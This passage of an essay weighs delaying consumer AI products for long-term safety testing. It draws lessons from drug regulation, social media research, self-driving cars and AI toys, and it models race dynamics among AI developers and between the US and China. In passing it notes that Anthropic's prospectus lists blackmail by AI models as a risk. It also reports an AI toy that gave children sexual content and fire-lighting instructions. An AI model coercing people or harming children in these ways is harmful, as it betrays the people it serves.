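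Children cannot consent in the same way, and the adults who decide for them don't live with the results. The harms of AI at work fall on people who never chose to use it. An employer saves money by hiring fewer beginners, its customers may pay less, and a graduate who has never used the product can't find a job. Release could pass the decision rule because the total gain exceeded the total loss, but the graduate would still be worse off unless somebody shared the gain.

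Companies have an incentive to release products early because delay loses them revenue immediately, whereas the harm from an early release may take years to appear and fall mostly on others. Drug regulators are biased towards delay because they face public anger when a drug they approved injures someone, but seldom hear from the families of people who died before an effective drug was approved. Most consumer chatbots have reached the public without needing any regulator's approval of their long-term effects, so the bias towards speed is the larger concern. A new approval agency could easily replace it with a bias towards delay.

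How long a delay should last also depends on who it would hurt. Investors can recover from a late launch, and most users of an entertainment app lose little by getting it next year. The case for waiting is strongest for products like these when they put children at risk of harm that may be permanent. It is weakest for a treatment that works in a short trial, when the patients are adults with no other care and doctors can stop the treatment if something goes wrong.

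## Comparisons with drugs, social media and other technologies

People who want AI tested for longer often compare it with drugs, which companies must test before selling, or with social media, which companies released without trials. People who would rather release products and watch what happens have a good example in self-driving cars, whose safety record comes from driving on public roads. How much these examples prove about AI depends on how soon harm appears and how easy it is to recognize.

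### Thalidomide and the rules for drugs

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for sleeplessness and nausea. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), handled a company's 1960 application to sell it in the United States. According to the FDA's account of her career, the company repeatedly sent what it believed was proof of safety, but Kelsey kept insisting on scientifically reliable evidence. She became more suspicious after a doctor reported in the British Medical Journal that long-term users had developed nerve damage. In late 1961, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide.

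Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, but about 20,000 Americans had already taken it in an unregulated trial, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. According to an FDA history, the law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and it put controls on clinical trials.

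Thalidomide is a better argument for testing the people most at risk than for running long tests. The nerve damage it caused took prolonged use, but the birth defects were visible within nine months of a mother taking the drug. Nobody had properly tested it in pregnancy, and a ten-year trial in men would have missed the defects. Chatbot research has a similar gap, since most trials have left out children.

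The table shows the usual trial phases, mostly as described in FDA's *Step 3*.

| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and immediate side effects |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Collect more safety data and plan the larger trials |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works; collect most of the safety data |
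| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Look for harm in wider use |

These tests stop many products. Only about a third of the drugs that enter phase 2 go on to phase 3.

The lengths in the table can mislead, because a three-year trial may give each patient the drug for only a few months. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news site MDedge. For drugs that people will take for years, an international guideline asks companies to follow at least 100 patients for a year. A year-long chatbot trial with 2,000 people per group would therefore be a stricter test of long-term effects than many drugs have to pass.

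### Harm discovered after approval

Drug regulators expect to miss some harm and keep looking for it after approval. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted 3 withdrawals, 61 new or stronger boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a label), and 59 public safety alerts. The medical reporter Janet Fricker wrote that 30.8% of the drugs had at least one of these within ten years of approval, and that the median time to the first was 4.2 years.

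The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, shows how a long trial can settle a safety question that shorter ones left open. The FDA approved it in 1999. Its maker, Merck, later ran a three-year trial to see whether the drug also prevented growths in the bowel, and found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck took it off the market in 2004, after tens of millions of people had used it. The company reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of use, but other researchers argued that it began earlier. Even a large randomized trial, then, may not show exactly when a harm begins.

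A more recent study found a higher rate of safety actions, but most were ordinary additions to the warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on the basis of signs such as a shrinking tumour. Of these, 36 (69%) later had some safety action, at a median of 2.2 years. Only six received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* reports that 14 of a different set of 37 cancer drugs gained a boxed warning after approval.

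A higher count can also mean that somebody looked harder for problems. In the study by Mooghali and colleagues, 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up included safety analyses later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have demanded those analyses for drugs it already considered risky, so the gap doesn't prove that the analyses led to more safety actions. Even so, a low count for a product that nobody monitors doesn't show that the product is safe.

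When a drug's harms are discovered after approval, it seldom leaves the market. More often, doctors learn to avoid it for certain patients. In *US postmarketed drug removals*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) found 166 drugs that had left the American market since 1955. The FDA withdrew 78, and manufacturers discontinued the other 88, often for commercial reasons. Discovering these harms depends on prescription records, which show who took what, and on doctors who report side effects. Nobody outside the companies that run chatbots keeps comparable records of their use.

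### How a chatbot differs from a drug

A thalidomide pill contains the same molecule today as in 1957, so doctors can still rely on what earlier studies found. They now prescribe it for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer, with strict precautions against pregnancy. But ChatGPT went through six numbered releases in the year after GPT-5, so the results of a long trial might no longer apply.

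A drug also has a dose and an approved use. Doctors sometimes prescribe it for other conditions, but they know which one the trials covered. A chatbot may write one person's invoices and advise another on a divorce, for as long as each likes. Its benefits and harms depend on the use, so a single verdict of "safe" would mean little. A drug also mostly affects the person who takes it, whereas AI can change the job prospects of someone who has never used it.

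Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) argues for treating companion chatbots like medical products. It puts the usual time to market at about nine years for a drug and seven for a medical device. A chatbot that entered a nine-year process when ChatGPT appeared in 2022 would reach the public in 2031 with a nine-year-old model. But the commentary's proposals are much narrower. They would keep minors away from companion chatbots and remove addictive features.

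The comparison with drugs works best for a product with a narrow purpose and a stable design. Therabot, which Dartmouth tested on people with particular disorders, is close to a medical treatment. A general assistant has many uses, so a regulator would have to choose which uses and users to test.

### Social media after twenty years

Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and spread gradually to other colleges before admitting anyone aged 13 or over in 2006. This unintentionally gave researchers a temporary comparison group. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used surveys that colleges had already collected to compare students who had Facebook with students who did not yet have it, and found that its arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations.

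The finding appeared 18 years after Facebook's launch, when the service had almost three billion users. It concerns an early version of the website, which had no smartphone app, so it may not apply to Instagram or TikTok. Still, Facebook's gradual release over two years produced better evidence about cause and effect than many later surveys of people who already had the product.

Once nearly everybody uses a technology, researchers can usually test its effects only by having people stop using it. Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who quit spent more time with friends and family and knew less about the news, and their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. A much larger experiment before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 people, found that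 six weeks off Facebook improved mood by 0.06 standard deviations and six weeks off Instagram by 0.04. These effects are about as small as the fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when they had ChatGPT users give up AI.

These experiments took individual adults off social media while most of their friends stayed on it. If social media harms teenagers by moving their whole social life onto phones, a teenager who quits alone may gain nothing and lose touch with friends. Testing for this kind of harm would require an experiment on whole schools or friendship groups.

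In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for effects as large as he suggests and found either no effect or small and mixed ones. She also pointed to evidence that teenagers who already have mental health problems use social media more.

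The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of about 355,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that this figure combined social media with television and girls with boys, and that the link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022) found that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged around 11 to 13 and boys aged around 14 to 15.

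A weak average correlation can't rule out serious harm to a minority, or harm to whole classes of children, including those who don't use the apps. But the fact that depression rose at the same time as phone ownership doesn't show that phones caused it. The experiments make a small harm to the typical adult fairly likely, but they don't show that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression. Two decades of research have not settled the question.

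More years of the same surveys probably wouldn't settle the disagreement either, because most of them lack a good comparison group. A rule that held back AI products until scientists agreed about their effects could therefore delay them indefinitely. Requiring a comparison group from the start would produce more useful evidence, even if scientists still disagreed about it.

### Australia's minimum age

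In December 2025, Australia began requiring large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. The ban offers another chance to compare outcomes with and without social media, this time by withdrawing it from a whole age group at once.

Australia's social media ban for under-16s has not reduced their use much so far. The online safety regulator, eSafety, found that the share with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March, and the share using social media at all fell from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the fall in accounts was statistically significant on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. Most children who had accounts before the ban had kept them or opened new ones, which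 the regulator blamed on poor age checks.

Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports similar results from a University of Newcastle study that followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. More than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms after three months. About two-thirds of participants had encountered an age check, but many checks required only their age or a photo. Between 15% and 19% used a fake account, and others borrowed an account. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, stayed level among younger children and rose among those over 16.

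Neither set of findings shows whether the ban improves mental health, and low compliance will make that hard to find out. If giving up social media improved a child's mental health by 0.1 standard deviations, but only 4.4% of children gave it up, the average for the whole age group would rise by 0.0044 standard deviations, far too little for an ordinary survey to detect. A study could therefore find no benefit even if the ban helped every child who obeyed it.

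The ban might also push children towards chatbots. The regulator found no statistically significant change in their chatbot use, according to *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026). That is only mildly reassuring, because children who are still on TikTok have little reason to look for a substitute.

### Self-driving cars

Test drives alone cannot show in advance that self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its baseline. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate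 to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same cars.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, expanded city by city instead. It opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and started a small service in Austin in 2024. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

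That is almost exactly RAND's minimum, yet Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. At the national average rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal accidents over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just be convincing. Serious injuries are more common and therefore easier to study. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of streets. That implies about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

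These are the company's own calculations, but outside researchers have also found a large benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the sort people normally report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

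The researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, because companies had to report even trivial scrapes. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish how far their cars drive without a human driver. They could not have learned much from the number of crashes alone. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

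Waymo updates its software too, and its safety figures combine the miles driven on every version. These figures measure the service's overall record, but a long good record could hide one bad update for a while. The company therefore also evaluates each new version before release, and a chatbot developer could do the same with short trials.

Researchers can learn a lot from expanding self-driving cars gradually, because crashes are immediate and obvious, and they know how often human drivers crash. It is harder to learn whether chatbots cause adolescents to lose touch with friends, because this happens slowly, isn't recorded the way a crash is, and might have happened anyway to an unknown number of them. California could also stop an expansion by suspending a company's driverless permits, whereas chatbots generally need no such permit. The state suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise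 within weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023.

Waiting for better self-driving cars also does fairly clear harm, because human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. Waymo cites another RAND study, whose modelling found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument depends on evidence that the new product reduces an existing harm, and nobody yet has such evidence for teenagers' companion chatbots.

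### Brain implants, toys and headsets

A brain implant records signals from the brain, and software turns them into speech or cursor movements. Because implanting one takes surgery, researchers start with very few people and watch them closely. Rubin and colleagues (2023) reported on 14 paralysed adults who received implants in the BrainGate trials between 2004 and 2021 and kept them for an average of 872 days. Six serious problems were related to the device, but none caused death or permanent disability.

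Fourteen people are too few to reveal uncommon harm. Even a complication that affects almost one patient in five has a 5% chance of affecting none of them. But starting with a small group lets developers correct mistakes before many people are exposed. In Neuralink's first human volunteer, many of the implant's threads pulled out of the brain within weeks of surgery in January 2024. The company changed its software to recover some of the lost performance and placed the threads deeper in the next patient.

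AI toys, including talking plush animals designed for children as young as three, reach children with far less study. American toy rules cover hazards such as lead, choking and fire, but they don't require a company to test how months of conversation affect a child's development. In 2025 the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, tried several AI toys, including Kumma, a bear from the Chinese start-up FoloToy that talked about sexual fetishes and explained how to light a match. FoloToy withdrew the bear, as the Cato Institute's *AI and Health Care* describes, then put it back on sale about a week later after a safety review. A week may be enough to block a topic, but it is far too short to learn whether a three-year-old with a talking bear plays less with other children.

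The Cato commentary argues against federal rules. Imaginary friends are common in early childhood and are generally associated with better social skills, and in one long study preschoolers learned more language from a storytelling robot when it responded to them like a companion. Cato would leave the choice to parents, with help from independent testers and voluntary standards, because strict rules might lock today's ideas about childhood into law.

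Parents can judge whether a toy is rude, but they are no better able than a regulator to see an effect that takes years to appear. Unlike an imaginary friend, a toy also has a manufacturer, and the commentary itself warns that a company could design one to encourage obsessive play or sell subscriptions. Voluntary standards could deal with both problems if somebody ran the necessary studies, but toy makers have little reason to pay for those studies.

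Virtual reality headsets cover the eyes and replace the user's surroundings with a computer-generated scene. Companies sell them like other electronics. In *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (2022), Biener and colleagues had 16 people work eight hours a day for five days in a headset, and another week at an ordinary desk. Eye strain, frustration and anxiety were higher in the headset, and two other volunteers quit on the first day. But the 16 showed signs of getting used to the headset by the end of the week, so a one-day test would have made it look worse.

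That study had 16 adults do office work for a week. In 2023, Meta lowered the minimum age for its Quest headsets from 13 to 10, with parents controlling the younger children's accounts. A child who starts at 10 may use a headset through most of adolescence, and a week-long study of adults provides almost no evidence about the effects of such long use.

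## Why a company or country that slows alone expects to lose

If a company ran a three-year trial before selling headsets to ten-year-olds, its rivals would have three years to sell their own headsets to those children. By the end of the trial, the children's friends might all own another brand. Researchers who study AI competition call this pressure "race dynamics". It arises when a competitor's reward depends on being ahead of the others, or at least level with them. The faster one competitor moves, the more reason the others have to hurry, even if they have to test less.

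### Two situations that look alike

Suppose two companies each choose either to slow down and test a product for a year, or to race and release it now. Each pair lists Company A's payoff first, in arbitrary units.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B can reason the same way, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from B to slow doesn't solve it, because even if A is certain B will keep its word, A still expects to get more by racing, 4 instead of 3.

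Now suppose that releasing an untested product while the rival waits is worth only 2, perhaps because customers distrust it or the company fears it.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by matching B's choice, whether B slows or races. This is a stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from slowing and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so A should slow when p is above one half.

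To slow down in a stag hunt, each company needs only enough assurance that the other will wait, which might come from a public commitment or an inspector's report. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs. In the first table, a fine of more than 1 on any company that raced would be enough, if somebody could tell who was racing.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a world in which AI may be safer if everyone slows together, but a lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. That fits both tables, since slowing alone brings 0 in each. The tables differ in what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals would wait. In a June 2026 report, quoted in Goldstein (2026), *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic said the incentive to defect quietly was enormous because "whoever continues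 while others pause could inherit the lead". That incentive makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma, at least for the most advanced models.

### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, generalized these tables while all three were working at OpenAI. In their analysis, a company should cooperate, by investing enough in safety, if

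p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where p is the chance that the rival cooperates too. The payoffs are a if both cooperate, b if the company cooperates alone, c if it alone defects and d if both defect. Five changes therefore make cooperation more attractive. The names below are theirs, and the examples apply them to product testing.

| Condition | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | An inspector confirms that the rival is running its trial |
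| Shared upside | a rises | The companies split the cost of a large trial |
| Low exposure | b rises | Customers wait for the company that launches late |
| Low advantage | c falls | App stores refuse products that nobody has tested |
| Shared downside | d falls | A scandal over one chatbot hurts sales of them all |

In the first table, trust alone never makes slowing the better choice. Even if one side is certain the other will slow (p = 1), it gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. Cutting the reward for racing alone from 4 to 2 turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, where slowing is the better choice for a side that is confident enough the other will slow too.

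Repeated agreements also discourage cheating, because a company that breaks one this year can expect its rivals to break the next. But this threat is weak if a single breakthrough could put one company permanently ahead. Companies that launch a new chatbot every few months should therefore find it easier to cooperate on product tests than on slowing a race to build AI that improves itself.

Being first may also be less of an advantage than companies suppose. The first company to enter a market can secure scarce staff and data and make it awkward for customers to leave, but later entrants can copy its research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the regulations are clearer. Askell and colleagues concede that a race to cut safety is less likely if the advantages of entering late often outweigh those of entering first, as researchers they cite have argued. Companion chatbots may be an exception,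 since someone who has spent a year telling one app about their life has a reason to stay.

Drug companies also compete to be first, but they don't usually skip safety trials. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make it expensive to sell unsafe drugs.

### How much safety competitors give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

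A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team weighs two effects of cutting its precautions slightly. The cut makes it more likely to win, but also makes a win more likely to end in disaster. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, these effects balance when

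s = μ ÷ (e × n)

where n is the number of teams. If the result is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. The table applies the formulas in the paper to μ = 2 and e = 1, and gives the chance of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do if it won, but a small cut in precautions still improves its chance of winning by as much as before. Extra teams can reduce the danger, however, when skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. The winner is then very likely to be a skilled team that had no need to cut corners, and adding teams makes this even more likely.

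Knowing more about skill can make teams less careful. A team that knows it is weak gives up precautions to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind gives them up to stay ahead. Reducing hostility lowers the chance of disaster in both cases. With two teams and e = 0.5, it falls from 33% to 19% when teams know only their own skill, and from 42% to 23% when they know everyone's.

Knowing how fast a rival is moving can make a race worse, but that doesn't mean AI companies should hide everything. Total secrecy would also hide their precautions, and sharing those can make cooperation possible. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

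The percentages apply only within the model, which has one race, one winner and one moment of danger. Competition between chatbot companies has no fixed end. The number of competitors is also unclear. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, but far fewer developers can afford to train a frontier model.

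People behave somewhat like the teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), researchers paired participants, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices immediately brought faster progress and more money, but each added to the player's risk, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers attributed unsafe choices to early habits, the opponent's moves and fear of falling behind, not just a taste for risk. The players had far less at stake than a company does, but they felt pressure to keep up even without investors to answer to.

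### When the harm falls on somebody else

In all of this work, the racers themselves are in danger. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster leaves the winner with nothing. *To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race in which safe developers pay more and move more slowly, while only the unsafe developer bears the risk of unsafe development. An executive who believes that an AI could kill everyone has a selfish reason to be careful.

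Gradual harm to health gives an executive much less reason to slow down. If a chatbot leaves some teenagers lonelier at 25, they and their families suffer most of the harm, years after the company earned the revenue. Economists call harm a negative externality when it falls on people who neither make nor buy the product, such as a graduate who can't find a first job. Harm to users can work in much the same way, because customers can't avoid a danger they can't see or demand a discount for it.

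The payoffs to the companies might then look like this.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose each company that races also harms its users, who lose 5 several years later. If both companies race, they gain 6 in total and their users lose 10. The companies would still rather race together than wait together, because waiting only delays their revenue. They face no dilemma, because the harm falls on users, who don't decide whether to race. Even if the companies trusted each other more or their chief executives held a summit, they would not choose to wait.

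Companies that fear losing control of AI may want an agreement to slow down for their own sake. They may have no such reason to agree to slow down over gradual harm to users unless someone makes them pay for it.

Liability would do that. If a company that races can expect to pay L in damages, the last table changes as follows.

| Expected damages (L) | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Both companies race, and both prefer that to waiting together |
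| Between 1 and 2 | Prisoner's dilemma: both race but would rather both wait |
| Between 2 and 3 | Stag hunt: each waits if it trusts the other to |
| More than 3 | Each waits whatever the other does |

If courts always made companies pay the full 5, both would wait. If injured users could prove their case half the time, L would be 2.5, and the companies would wait only if they trusted each other to. If one in ten could prove it, L would be 0.5, too little to change what either company does. Fewer than one in ten may be able to prove their case when the harm is as gradual and common as loneliness.

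Even a small amount of liability can help if it makes indifferent companies prefer that they all slow down. Each may still gain by not slowing, but they then have a reason to want a common rule. With more liability, each company may be willing to keep an agreement as long as it trusts the others to keep it. But liability has an upper limit for the worst disasters. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophe caused by AI might be too large for any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, to cover.

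That warning comes from a prospectus, the document in which a company describes its business and risks before selling shares to the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers harm to other people only where that harm might also hurt Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills. Chakravorti, who is dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School and keeps a public register of AI harms, wants the company to publish a second document about risks to everyone else. A prospectus is written for investors, so the omission is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. But it does suggest that the company's lawyers, who listed risks including blackmail by AI models and human extinction, didn't expect doctors' loss of skills to cost shareholders much.

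Real companies are less focused on profit than the ones in the tables. Their staff have children and moral concerns, and some managers would give up profit to avoid hurting people. Askell and colleagues treat companies as driven purely by profit only to study a bad case, and they warn that describing companies this way can help make it true.

### Revenue, investors and money already promised

Anthropic's updated prospectus of 2 November 2026 shows how much a frontier developer has at stake. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that quarterly revenue had risen from $1.4 billion a year earlier to $17 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Operating expenses rose faster than revenue over the quarter, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, turning an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed expensive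 short-term contracts for computing power.

Customers can leave quickly. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Lower prices and discounts alone reduced revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

Anthropic's costs are much harder to reduce. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) explains that some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. If customers moved to a rival's better model, Anthropic's income could fall within weeks while these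 payments continued.

A company is also under pressure to earn back what it spent on training a model before the model goes out of date, which happens quickly. OpenAI kept GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT for only four months, so a year-long trial before release would have lasted longer than its whole time there. If one developer had to test every version for a year and its rivals didn't, it would be selling only old models.

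But a delay wouldn't necessarily ruin Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Even with no revenue, that would cover about eight quarters of operating expenses at the third quarter's level, though some of the spending it has promised would be extra. The company could afford to hold back one consumer product for a year, but it fears losing its place among the leaders.

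Investors add to the pressure, though less directly than in most companies. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have both had to persuade Wall Street that they are growing fast and governments that their models are safe. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. A company owned by its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board, so shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to race. But they can sell their shares, which would hurt employees who receive part of their pay in stock and make it more expensive to raise money.

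Even with these protections, Anthropic does not plan to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that any wider effort to pace development would have to include the whole industry. He also says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to build better AI. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that the models' abilities may grow faster than its safety measures.

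*Pacing the Frontier*, which asks governments to act, says that no lab can step back alone because of "intense competitive pressure". More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to Axios.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Governments face the same kind of payoff table, with military and economic power in place of sales. Supporters of racing argue that if the United States slows down, China will take the lead, and that if China slows down, the United States should keep racing to extend its advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that this view treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is always the better choice.

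They reject that view, arguing that racing increases the risk of disaster for the country that does it, may bring smaller benefits than supporters expect, and makes the other side more likely to race. If they are right, racing may not be in a country's own interest. Their argument is strongest if losing control of AI would badly hurt both countries, and weaker if leaders think they can manage the risk or that a rival will race whatever they do.

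The fear of losing the lead has some basis. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the most advanced American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Goldstein thinks the American advantage may not last, because it rests mainly on better access to computing power, which China is determined to obtain.

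How quickly Chinese developers would catch up during an American pause depends partly on where their progress comes from. One source is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. The method is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

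Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI was narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much distillation has contributed, and both governments have an interest in the answer.

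Suppose American developers lead Chinese developers by seven months and stop for three. If Chinese developers make all their progress independently, they end up four months behind. If half of it depends on copying new American models, they end up five and a half months behind. After a twelve-month pause, Chinese developers would be five months ahead in the first case and still a month behind in the second. So American developers probably wouldn't lose their lead in a short pause, but they could in a long one. The case against slowing down is weaker if Chinese progress depends more on American models.

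Slower deployment would also limit distillation, because a Chinese company can't collect answers from a model it can't use. An American developer that kept training new models but released them more slowly would give foreign competitors less to copy. The delays would reduce its revenue and feedback from customers, but they wouldn't cause it to lose its research lead the way a long halt in training might.

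### Keeping companion chatbots from children

The China argument is much weaker for the products at the centre of the debate over long-term health. Keeping companion chatbots from American children would do little to slow frontier research or the search for cures. The main effect would be to reduce some companies' users and income.

China has already imposed its own restrictions. In late December 2025, it published draft rules on addiction and other psychological harm from humanlike chatbots. Singer and Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment describe the draft as a marked expansion of China's AI regulation. Five government departments issued the final version in April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July.

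China's rules forbid companies from offering virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other humanlike services. Companies must identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits. Parents can see summaries of their children's use and block particular characters. Users of any age who show signs of dependence must get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. The rules also ban designs meant to replace real social contact or cause addiction.

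A company must file a safety assessment before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores have to check for the assessment before they list the app, which reduces the advantage of launching without one. The assessment includes training data, emergencies and child protection, but companies don't have to run a trial of long-term effects.

China's rules exempt customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, as long as the service doesn't involve continuing emotional interaction. China thus restricted the use most likely to foster attachment and left alone the uses that matter most for productivity and science. It evidently didn't believe that protecting children from virtual romantic partners would make it lose the AI race.

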